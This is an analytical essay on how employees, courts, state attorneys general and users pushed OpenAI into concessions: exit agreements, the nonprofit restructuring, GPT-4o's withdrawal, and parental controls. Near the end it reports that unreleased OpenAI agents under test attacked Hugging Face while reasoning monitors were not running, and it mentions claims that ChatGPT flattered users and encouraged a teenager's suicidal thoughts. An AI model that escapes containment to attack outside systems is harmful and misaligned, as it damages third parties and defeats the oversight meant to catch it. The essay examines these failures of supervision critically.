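The scandal began when Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resigned. Together they had led the team that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. Leike at first wrote only "I resigned", but on 17 May he explained that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities until they "reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024).

Piper's first report came out the same day. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Piper's sources saw this as a change of policy. On 18 May Altman apologised, saying he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed".

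The documents that Vox published on 22 May made this harder to believe. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a letter telling departing employees to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their equity. Altman had signed the founding papers of the company that held the equity, and those papers allowed OpenAI to cancel the equity or block its sale. He may have signed without reading every clause, so the signatures don't prove that he lied, but they do show that he had the chance to know.

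Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. If OpenAI was already rewriting its exit papers, Piper may only have sped up the change. But that spring the company had still been pressing people to sign. It gave two departing employees seven days to accept, and told one who asked for more time that refusing "could impact your equity". At least the decision to contact hundreds of former employees and release them from promises they had already made looks like a concession, because nothing suggests that OpenAI had already planned to do that.

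Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, faced questions at the weekly staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). The next day OpenAI wrote to former employees. It promised not to cancel their equity, removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

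The release did not cover "mutual" promises, where OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the leaver. Ordinary employees rarely get such terms, so the exception probably covers few people. But they are likely to be senior, and may know more than most about how OpenAI's leaders behave.

By early June, only five people had said publicly that OpenAI had released them. One former employee noticed that the release letter lifted the ban on criticism but not the ban on mentioning the agreement, and asked permission before speaking. Others told a journalist privately that they had been released too, so the low public count doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise. That summer the company told US senators that it would not enforce the clauses, again except for mutual ones, according to NDTV (2024).

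### Shares that nobody could sell

Shares in a private company are of little use to someone who can't sell them. OpenAI's staff could sell theirs only in occasional "tender offers", when the company arranged for investors to buy. After one departing employee refused to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his equity and threatened instead to bar him from all future sales. The company could do that and still say truthfully that it had never taken anyone's equity away. The letter of 23 May did not settle the issue of access to these sales.

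Former employees kept asking about share sales. In at least two earlier sales, they could sell only $2 million of shares each, compared with $10 million for current staff, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024). People who had joined competitors had to sell through a separate process. OpenAI said this was because the law required it to share certain information with everyone in the same sale, which in the past had included detailed financial data and unpublished facts about its dealings with Microsoft.

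About two weeks later OpenAI made further concessions, as CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reported. It set the same sales limit for current and former staff, let people working at competitors take part in the official sales, and gave up the power to force people who had left to sell their shares back. Current staff would still come first if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.

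OpenAI seems to have kept to the new rules. In December 2024, about 400 current and former employees could sell shares to the Japanese investor SoftBank, up to $10 million each. Former staff could sell at least $2 million, and more if there was room in the sale, according to Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge*. Even Amodei and two other founders of Anthropic appeared to qualify. Former employees were also included in a planned $6 billion sale that Fortune (2025) reported the following August.

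### Why OpenAI gave way so quickly

OpenAI's own employees had the most leverage to make it release its former staff that week, though nobody had the legal power to force it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that six months earlier, after the board dismissed Altman, the vast majority of employees threatened to quit unless he returned. In May 2024 they had reason to side with those who had left, because they would one day be former employees too. Recruits had the same reason to worry, since OpenAI was asking them to accept equity in place of salary. One person who resigned in June told colleagues that, after hearing the leaders' explanations, "my trust in them has been completely broken".

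The press told a simple story in which a company devoted to benefiting humanity had threatened to take departing employees' savings. The story also came out in the same month that the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of imitating her voice.

OpenAI's legal position was also doubtful. An employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual". When the departing employee who had a lawyer challenged the first threat, OpenAI changed its approach instead of defending the threat, which suggests it was not confident of winning. The restrictions on share sales were more ordinary. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI was taking a tough approach but was "far from the only company" to do so.

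By comparison, OpenAI had little to lose by conceding. The estimates below are rough and cover only what it could have expected at the time.

| What OpenAI gave up | Direct cost | Competitive cost |
|---|---|---|
| The threat to cancel vested equity | Almost none, if it never meant to carry the threat out | None |
| The lifelong ban on criticism | More criticism from people who know the company well | Small, unless it puts off recruits or customers |
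| Lower sale limits for former staff | Less control over who sells, and when | Very small |
| Separate sales for people at competitors | Some secrecy about its finances | Small, but real |

The first two rows fit the view that labs concede only what rivals cannot exploit, but they fit the leverage view equally well, because the pressure was strong and OpenAI had little to lose by conceding. The last row fits the competitive view less well. OpenAI had said it was protecting sensitive information from people who worked for its rivals, but then it let those people into the same sales. It also made leaving for a rival less expensive for its own researchers. OpenAI did give its competitors something, though neither loss comes close to months of lead time.

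### The right to warn, and Anthropic's clauses

The ban on criticism was only one reason insiders kept quiet. Beth Barnes, METR's head of research and a former OpenAI employee who had signed the agreement, commented on the *Canaries* post that confidentiality agreements mattered more. They cover anything a person saw at work, so the ban on criticism affected only remarks based on public information. Barnes added that labs can punish critics informally, for example by collaborating with them less or making life harder for their friends who work there.

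On 4 June 2024, 12 days after the release, 13 current and former lab employees asked for more in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, four of whom were still there, and two came from Google DeepMind. They asked every leading AI company to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and never punish such criticism through people's equity;
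- create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI had already conceded most of the first point. The last would be a far bigger concession for a lab, because the lab would lose some control over its secrets and a rival could learn from whatever was disclosed.

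Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. That summer, after a critic said publicly that the company had used secret non-disparagement agreements, its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that such clauses had been standard in its severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. A person who refused to sign would therefore have lost a severance payment but kept the equity they had already earned.

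McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had plainly forbidden it, and Anthropic then released that person from the whole agreement. The company began its review about a week after OpenAI's reversal but explained it only when challenged, so outside pressure probably had more to do with the announcement than with the review. By then the change could hardly hurt Anthropic competitively, since its main rival had already made it.

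In July, after OpenAI's retreat, anonymous whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate the company's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that the old terms made no exception for reports to the SEC and required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also pointed out that the SEC had penalised the engineering firm KBR over similar wording in 2015, even though KBR had agreed to correct it.

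The SEC still enforces the rule they relied on. In May 2026 it fined the retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026). But the rule protects people who report possible securities violations to the SEC, not those who warn the public about a dangerous model. Campaigners want Congress to close that gap by passing an AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and Whistleblower Network News was still carrying their petition in 2026.

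On 1 August 2024, soon after the SEC complaint, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Altman, citing the complaint and the right-to-warn letter. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of the revised agreements and for the number of times employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities.

### Did OpenAI free its own opponents?

The concession may have had greater consequences for OpenAI than it expected. In April 2025, 12 former employees asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Musk's lawsuit accusing the company of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). Former staff also joined the wider campaign against OpenAI's restructuring. Under the old agreements, people who signed and then spoke out like this would have risked their equity.

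Todor Markov, one of the 12, provides the best evidence of a link. In a sworn declaration, he said that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the exit agreements. Markov concluded that Altman was probably misleading them about other things too, including OpenAI's charter, its published promise to put humanity's interests first. He told Fortune that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity. Since he described what Altman had told employees, he was probably still at OpenAI in May 2024 and left on the new terms. Under the old terms, he would have had to give up that equity to make the declaration.

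The evidence for the rest of the group is thinner. Jacob Hilton had signed the old agreement and was released from it in 2024, but Kokotajlo and Gretchen Krueger were never under the ban and could have opposed OpenAI anyway. Krueger criticised its record on accountability and transparency on 22 May 2024, the day before the release letters went out, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Leike had spoken out even earlier. The release also didn't end people's fear of speaking. Six of the right-to-warn letter's 13 signatories stayed anonymous, and all six were current or former OpenAI employees.

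Opposition from former employees could have cost OpenAI a lot of money even if it only slightly raised the chance that the restructuring would fail. As a hypothetical example, if the restructuring was worth $10 billion to OpenAI and their opposition made it one percentage point more likely to fail, the expected loss would be $100 million, far more than the cost of rewriting some exit agreements. Nobody has measured how much their opposition mattered.

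OpenAI would have suffered some of this loss even if it had refused to release anyone from the agreements. Markov objected to the original agreements and Altman's denial, not to the decision to withdraw them. Keeping the ban might have silenced some critics for longer, but it would have given OpenAI's remaining staff another reason to distrust the company.

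## A reversal under legal threat: OpenAI's nonprofit control

The former employees who went to court against OpenAI in 2025 opposed a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the company. OpenAI announced the plan in December 2024, dropped the most disputed part in May 2025, and completed a revised version that October. The dispute is a good test of whether outsiders can make a lab give up something valuable, because two state officials could challenge the plan in court and much of OpenAI's funding depended on completing some version of it.

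### A charity with a company inside it

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity funded by donations. By 2018 its board had realised that donations would never pay for enough computing power, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. To raise more money, the board set up a company in 2019 that could accept investment, and kept control of it. The company warned investors that its mission came before profit and that it might never make a profit.

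OpenAI also capped investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, according to ProMarket, an online publication at the University of Chicago's business school. The nonprofit would get anything beyond that. It also reserved the right to govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

The staff revolt that reversed Altman's dismissal in November 2023 showed that the board's control was weaker in practice than on paper.

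Under its plan of December 2024, OpenAI would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hold a minority of the shares and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. The *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) quotes these words from OpenAI's announcement. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped to organise.

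OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. Its lawyers wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because the company could not offer them ordinary shares, and that the investments it did secure depended on "near-term structure changes". ProMarket reported that the Japanese investor SoftBank had promised $40 billion but could cut that to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of 2025. The lawyers also noted that Musk's xAI had raised more than $12 billion, that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion that year, and that Google planned to spend $75 billion.

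OpenAI had an interest in making the old structure sound unworkable. Luigi Zingales, an economist and ProMarket's faculty director, opposed the plan. He argued that a cap on returns of 100 times the investment hardly limits fundraising, and he thought the real aim was to escape the nonprofit's mandate. But SoftBank's terms are better evidence of whether the old structure limited fundraising than either side's opinion, since they put up to $20 billion at risk.

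### Who could stop the plan

The state attorneys general mattered most. California law gives its attorney general, Rob Bonta, the main responsibility for supervising charities and protecting their assets. This includes out-of-state charities that do business in California, such as OpenAI, which is incorporated in Delaware but has its headquarters in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit. For OpenAI those people are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

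The legal case against the plan started from the duty of a charity's directors to use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's nonprofit had two very valuable assets: control of the company and the right to all profits above the caps. If the directors gave these up for too little, or in a way that did not serve the mission, they could be breaching their duties, and an attorney general could ask a court to stop them.

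That power falls slightly short of a veto, because a judge might have sided with OpenAI. The company's lawyers hinted that they disputed how far California's authority went, but saw no point in arguing about it while the two sides were cooperating. SoftBank's deadline strengthened the threat, because a lawsuit still running at the end of 2025 could have cost OpenAI $20 billion even if the company eventually won.

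Both officials started work well before the plan was final. Jennings opened a review on 9 October 2024, after reading news about OpenAI's intentions, and later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to value the deal. Bonta's office had been investigating since about the spring of 2024, judging by the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). By January 2025, his office was asking how OpenAI would move assets out of the charity, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* (2025).

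Most of the other opponents could only try to persuade the two attorneys general. On 9 April 2025, a group of charities, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to block the restructuring, value the nonprofit's assets properly and transfer them to charities independent of OpenAI. The same month, Not For Private Gain published an open letter to both attorneys general, signed by former employees, academics and civic leaders. The letter argued that OpenAI had never explained how giving up control would serve its mission.

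In their court filing, the former employees described nonprofit control as "a crucial part" of OpenAI's strategy and said it had helped the company recruit and reassured staff that it would not stray from its mission. In May, OpenAI's lawyers quoted these passages to Bonta to praise the 2019 structure. They could quote them comfortably only because OpenAI had by then promised to keep the nonprofit in control.

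Musk, who had donated $38 million to OpenAI in its early years, took the more direct route of suing it for abandoning its purpose. According to Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism, the judge said she could block the restructuring if Musk had the right to sue. But he also owned a rival, and Bonta's office refused him permission to sue on the state's behalf. In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. OpenAI called the bid a sham, but the petitioners could now cite a price more than three times the $30 billion in shares that OpenAI was reportedly considering giving the nonprofit.

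Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, could also withhold its consent. It wanted better commercial terms and was not campaigning for nonprofit control. OpenAI therefore had to satisfy both officials protecting a charity and investors who wanted ordinary shares.

### The reversal

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control. Altman credited the decision to conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. He told reporters that Musk's lawsuit played no part in the decision. Oreskovic (2025) doubted this claim in *OpenAI's retreat from shedding its nonprofit control raises new questions*.

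The Delaware Department of Justice also says that OpenAI changed its plan after "prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. This is plausible because OpenAI had publicly committed to the opposite course only four months earlier and had strong financial reasons to continue. Still, officials have an incentive to take credit, and companies have an incentive to flatter their regulators.

OpenAI may also have kept the nonprofit in control to guard against a takeover. In February 2025, shortly after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit as a defence against a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain cites this report. If the nonprofit chose the company's directors, neither Musk nor a large investor could easily replace them, so Altman and his colleagues had something to gain by keeping it in charge. The report came before the open letter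 and the petition, but after both state inquiries had started. Musk's bid may therefore have made the concession easier, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI later accepted state oversight.

Ten days after the reversal, OpenAI's lawyers told Bonta it was "just not true" that the company proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control. They were answering a petition from April, when OpenAI still planned to do so.

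The day after the announcement, Rose Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, welcomed it in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?* (2025), but asked, "what's going to back that up?" She wanted to know who would choose each board's directors and how the nonprofit would learn what the company was building. Negotiations over those details took nearly six months. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October, and Jennings issued a "statement of no objection" the next day.

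### Three structures compared

The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's comparison and on California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Nonprofit's board runs the whole company | Company runs itself | Company runs itself, but the nonprofit chooses its board and has a veto on safety |
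| Board appointments | Nonprofit's directors are in charge themselves | Nonprofit votes as a minority shareholder | Nonprofit alone appoints directors; it can remove them, and so can a large majority of shareholders |
| Profit caps | Yes, with everything above them going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned; OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that they would go | None |
| Nonprofit's ownership | About 2%, according to a 2023 report, plus profits above the caps | Reportedly $30 billion, or roughly 9–19% | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
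| Safety decisions | Mission comes before profit | Directors at best balance the mission against profit | Directors may consider only the mission |
| State oversight | Of the whole company, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the company | Of the nonprofit's remaining powers, with regular meetings and advance notice |

The warrant gives the nonprofit a right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, or about 17% a year. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the nonprofit would get. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the nonprofit a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

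The nonprofit entirely lost its special right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, so OpenAI could have chosen not to sell AGI at all. Not For Private Gain describes the loss as regrettable but concedes that such a right would have been hard to combine with a stock-market listing.

### The concessions that matter most

Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the two states' agreements, although California's memorandum numbers its conditions from 1 to 21. Some concessions are modest. The company must keep its headquarters in California, unless its directors' legal duties require otherwise. It must publish an annual report on its mission, and directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in how their duties differ. The company also promised to keep reducing risks to teenagers, but did not specify any measures in that promise.

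The most important condition, set out in the company's founding certificate, bars directors from considering shareholders' financial interests when they make decisions about safety and security. For example, if postponing a model for two months would lose OpenAI $500 million in sales but reduce the chance of a serious accident, its directors would have to disregard the shareholders' loss. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh that loss against the risk of an accident.

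The rule against considering profit still lets directors consider competition. They could argue that a delay would let a less careful rival win the race, and that this would harm humanity. OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument for the restructuring, saying that the mission would suffer if better-funded companies overtook OpenAI. The agreements also don't define the limits of "safety and security", and the rule doesn't explicitly cover other areas where profit and the mission can conflict, such as lobbying.

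The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee enforces the rule. It can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee already had these powers, set out in a non-public document from September 2024. OpenAI's concession was to leave them with the nonprofit and make them binding, whereas the December plan had given the nonprofit no role in safety. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on the nonprofit's board but cannot sit on the company's. He can attend the company's board meetings and see everything its directors see.

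Only the nonprofit can appoint directors, because it holds all the Class N shares, a special type that carries that power. A two-thirds vote of the shares can remove a director, but no more than a third of the board can be removed this way in any year. The nonprofit owns 26% of the shares, so if it opposed a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote in favor. Investors would therefore find it hard to remove directors at present, though it will become easier if new share issues shrink the nonprofit's stake.

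A more immediate weakness is that the two boards overlap. When the restructuring closed, every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit's board was mostly overseeing its own members. Todor Markov, the former employee who had accused Altman of lying, thought this was less serious than it looked, because the nonprofit's directors have a legal duty to its mission and the attorneys general can enforce it.

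Unlike the promises that labs made at the White House and in Seoul, these terms are enforceable. A court in San Francisco can settle disputes over the memorandum, and OpenAI can't end it without the attorney general's consent. Senior executives must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before agreeing to weaken its rights, and pay for any experts the state hires to examine such a change. Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was willing to go to court.

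One of the 20 concessions is a promise in OpenAI's Charter, which predates the company, to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. Not For Private Gain calls the Charter's survival important, but the memorandum only requires the company to publish the Charter as a description of its principles. The promise is not in the company's founding certificate, so it is doubtful that anyone could force OpenAI to keep it.

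### A victory or a successful conversion?

Not For Private Gain called the result a "substantial improvement" on the December plan but said it did nothing to advance OpenAI's charitable mission. Markov said it was better than he had expected. 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with campaign lawyer Tyler Whitmer, stressed that the attorneys general had kept their authority and gained "additional hooks" to use against the company.

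Other opponents thought OpenAI had won. In its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, the consumer group Public Citizen had asked both officials to reject even the revised plan. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), its co-president, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Obsolete argued that OpenAI had largely got what it originally wanted, and that the public saw a victory because the announcement kept the word "control".

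These critics and the campaigners mostly agree on the facts but compare the outcome with different starting points. The nonprofit gained in almost every row of the table compared with the December plan. It did worse compared with the 2019 structure, and its most expensive loss was the profit caps.

Whether the nonprofit is better off with a 26% stake than under the old profit caps depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. If investors never reach their caps, the caps are worth nothing to the nonprofit, and 26% of the company is far better than 2%. If OpenAI is very successful, the nonprofit would have received more under the caps. Using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about the value of AGI, Obsolete estimated that OpenAI could be worth $30.9 trillion. The nonprofit would have received the overwhelming majority of that under the old caps, whereas a 26% stake would be worth about $8 trillion,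 before counting the warrant or any dilution. This scenario is extreme, but it is the one the caps were meant to address. Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the difference accurately, because the company has disclosed neither the current caps nor the size of the warrant.

Both readings are partly right. OpenAI gave way on who chooses the directors and who can stop a release, which investors were prepared to tolerate, but not on the caps, which investors wanted to remove. The attorneys general could have fought over the caps but chose not to, perhaps because they doubted they would win or feared driving away a large employer. OpenAI executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California, although Altman later said he had promised Bonta that it would stay even if he sued.

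Senator Chris Coons of Delaware praised the agreement, saying it kept a nonprofit in control and gave OpenAI the flexibility to compete (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025).

### What it cost OpenAI against its rivals

O'Brien and Beaty pointed out that Anthropic and xAI were already public benefit corporations in May 2025 and that no nonprofit controlled either. The December plan would have made OpenAI much like them. The settlement left OpenAI with obligations that the other two did not have, so the difference between the plan and the settlement is a fair measure of what OpenAI conceded.

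OpenAI lost little or no funding by reversing course. SoftBank's original terms had called for OpenAI to become a fully for-profit company, but Altman said in May that the investment was still on track under the new plan. He also told reporters that the revised structure was "well over the bar" of what OpenAI needed to raise money. By late October, SoftBank had approved the remaining $22.5 billion.

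Microsoft agreed to the restructuring in return for a stake of roughly 27% and an OpenAI commitment to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. OpenAI would have needed Microsoft's consent as an investor for the December plan too.

The nonprofit's larger stake left less for other shareholders. If the December plan would have given the nonprofit 9–19%, then 26% is an extra 7 to 17 percentage points, worth $35–85 billion at the $500 billion valuation implied by the settlement. That value went to a charity instead of to future investors and staff. This left OpenAI with less equity to offer recruits, but it didn't reduce the company's budget for computing power.

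The safety committee could set OpenAI back more, because a rival can use any delay to catch up. Kolter testified in 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to two models, and that its requests for more information had held up others. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reports his testimony, notes that OpenAI has not explained when or why these delays happened. The committee already had power over releases before the restructuring, so some of the delays may have been unrelated to the settlement. But under the December plan, the company could have removed that power altogether.

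Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given people other than ordinary investors power over its board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general matters when the company listed on the stock market in November 2026, and that an independent trust can appoint a majority of its directors. But Anthropic chose its arrangement, and it does not have to give any attorney general three weeks' notice of changes.

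On balance, OpenAI gave up a good deal of freedom and some secrecy, but nothing that demonstrably put it behind its rivals. This fits poorly with the leverage view's larger claim, because the attorneys general had about as much power over a lab as any outsider has had since 2023, yet did not obtain a concession that clearly weakened OpenAI's competitive position. The result also fits poorly with the competitive view, because OpenAI accepted a permanent check on its releases that no rival had to match, and could not know in advance how much the check would delay them.

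### The first year

Musk's lawsuit reached trial in Oakland in April 2026. He sought hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. On 18 May, a jury of nine found after two hours that he had sued too late. The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. She said so much evidence supported the verdict that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune (2026).

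The verdict did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust", and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict still removed the last large legal obstacle to a stock-market listing. It also showed that the attorneys general could do much more than a private litigant, since they had won binding terms from OpenAI without going to trial.

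OpenAI has met the conditions that are easiest to check. It had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board, and it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, called this the bare minimum. Nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on the company's board as well.

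Conditions about the quality of oversight are harder to judge. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the safety committee had its own staff, although the company must give the nonprofit the people and resources it reasonably needs. The nonprofit had hired people to give away money but had no chief executive. The safety committee's members were part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees.

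The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first event to seriously test that arrangement. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the model test but advised that stopping it "was not required". About 700 agents later took part in the attack, and OpenAI had not been running its reasoning monitors on those tests. How to contain and supervise an unreleased model is a safety decision, so the directors had to make it without regard to profit. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warnings. If it had not, its right to halt releases was of little use, because the models did the damage before OpenAI released them.

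Bonta has since sued both the nonprofit and the company over the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses them of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper supervision. It cites California's law on unfair competition and public nuisance. Although Bonta had agreed not to object to the restructuring, the memorandum preserved his power to bring such claims.

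A stock-market listing would test the settlement again. OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for one in June 2026, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). The nonprofit can appoint directors only while it holds its Class N shares, which its board may decide to give up. New public investors may press it to do so. If it agreed, Bonta would have at least 21 days to object. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, raised the opposite possibility, that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board. It would then own almost none of the company it controlled, and other shareholders could remove directors more easily because the nonprofit would no longer have 26% of the votes.

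## Pressure from users, staff and voters: products, military contracts and data centres

Users, employees and voters can rarely ask a judge to stop a lab's plans, as the attorneys general could with OpenAI's restructuring. But labs depend on users for subscription revenue and on employees for research, and voters can keep data centres out of their towns. Between August 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI made four changes after pressure from these groups, sometimes alongside lawsuits or pressure from state officials, and Anthropic made one. Nobody in these disputes was asking a lab to slow its frontier work.

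### Paying users and GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed its older models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, noted that there was "no deprecation period at all", so users had no time to prepare. Many had grown attached to GPT-4o, which was warmer and more flattering than its successor. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

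Altman took questions on Reddit the next day. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that users filled the thread with complaints and some cancelled their subscriptions. Altman promised there to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman had promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever withdrew it. OpenAI also let paying users send up to 3,000 messages a week to GPT-5's slower reasoning mode.

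Users almost certainly caused OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. The company had just withdrawn the model, and no accident or official inquiry explains why it reversed that decision within a day. OpenAI (2026) later said it had restored the model after "clear feedback" from some paying users, who wanted more time to switch and preferred GPT-4o's style. It restored access only for paying users, which suggests that it was more worried about losing subscriptions than about complaints.

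The reversal meant OpenAI needed more computing power, since it had to keep running an old model and allow more use of one that was expensive to run. The subscriptions it kept were probably worth more than the extra computing, because unhappy users could have moved to Claude or Google's Gemini.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). That figure understates its popularity among paying users, the only ones who could choose it. If one user in 20 was paying, for instance, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of paying users. But even that 2% could harm OpenAI much less by leaving than the much larger group that had lost its usual model in August.

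Users protested again, and some tried to build their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). OpenAI went ahead anyway. Fifteen days' notice was better than none, but people who relied on the model every day could reasonably say it was not "plenty". The concession had lasted six months, roughly until too few customers still cared about it.

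### Lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had used GPT-4o, the model that subscribers wanted back, before he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, two weeks after the model returned, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market. Some customers were therefore pressing OpenAI to keep its chatbot warm and agreeable, while bereaved families wanted it made less so.

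OpenAI responded on the day of the lawsuit by acknowledging that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations and saying it would introduce parental controls. A week later it promised them within a month, and it released them on 29 September. Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off some features, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating users' ages and applying stricter settings to those it thought were under 18.

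State attorneys general Bonta and Jennings also wrote to OpenAI on 5 September 2025 about deaths linked to ChatGPT. They had not yet decided whether to oppose its restructuring, so OpenAI had a strong reason to satisfy them. The following week, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information about chatbots and children from seven companies, including OpenAI. The lawsuit best explains OpenAI's first promise, which came before both actions. The attorneys general may have had more influence on how quickly OpenAI carried it out.

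OpenAI may already have been planning some of these controls, but it had not publicly set a date for them before the Raines sued. The one-month deadline is therefore the clearest part of the concession.

The controls required engineering work and probably reduced use by some teenagers. Adults whom OpenAI wrongly estimates to be children must prove their age or accept a restricted service. Few teenagers pay for ChatGPT themselves, so OpenAI probably lost little revenue at first, though it may lose future customers who get used to another chatbot.

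OpenAI's competitors soon introduced restrictions too. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, and the companion service Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters in November. A California law on companion chatbots took effect in January 2026. These changes made it harder for rivals to attract teenagers by offering fewer restrictions, but OpenAI had made its promise before it could count on any of them.

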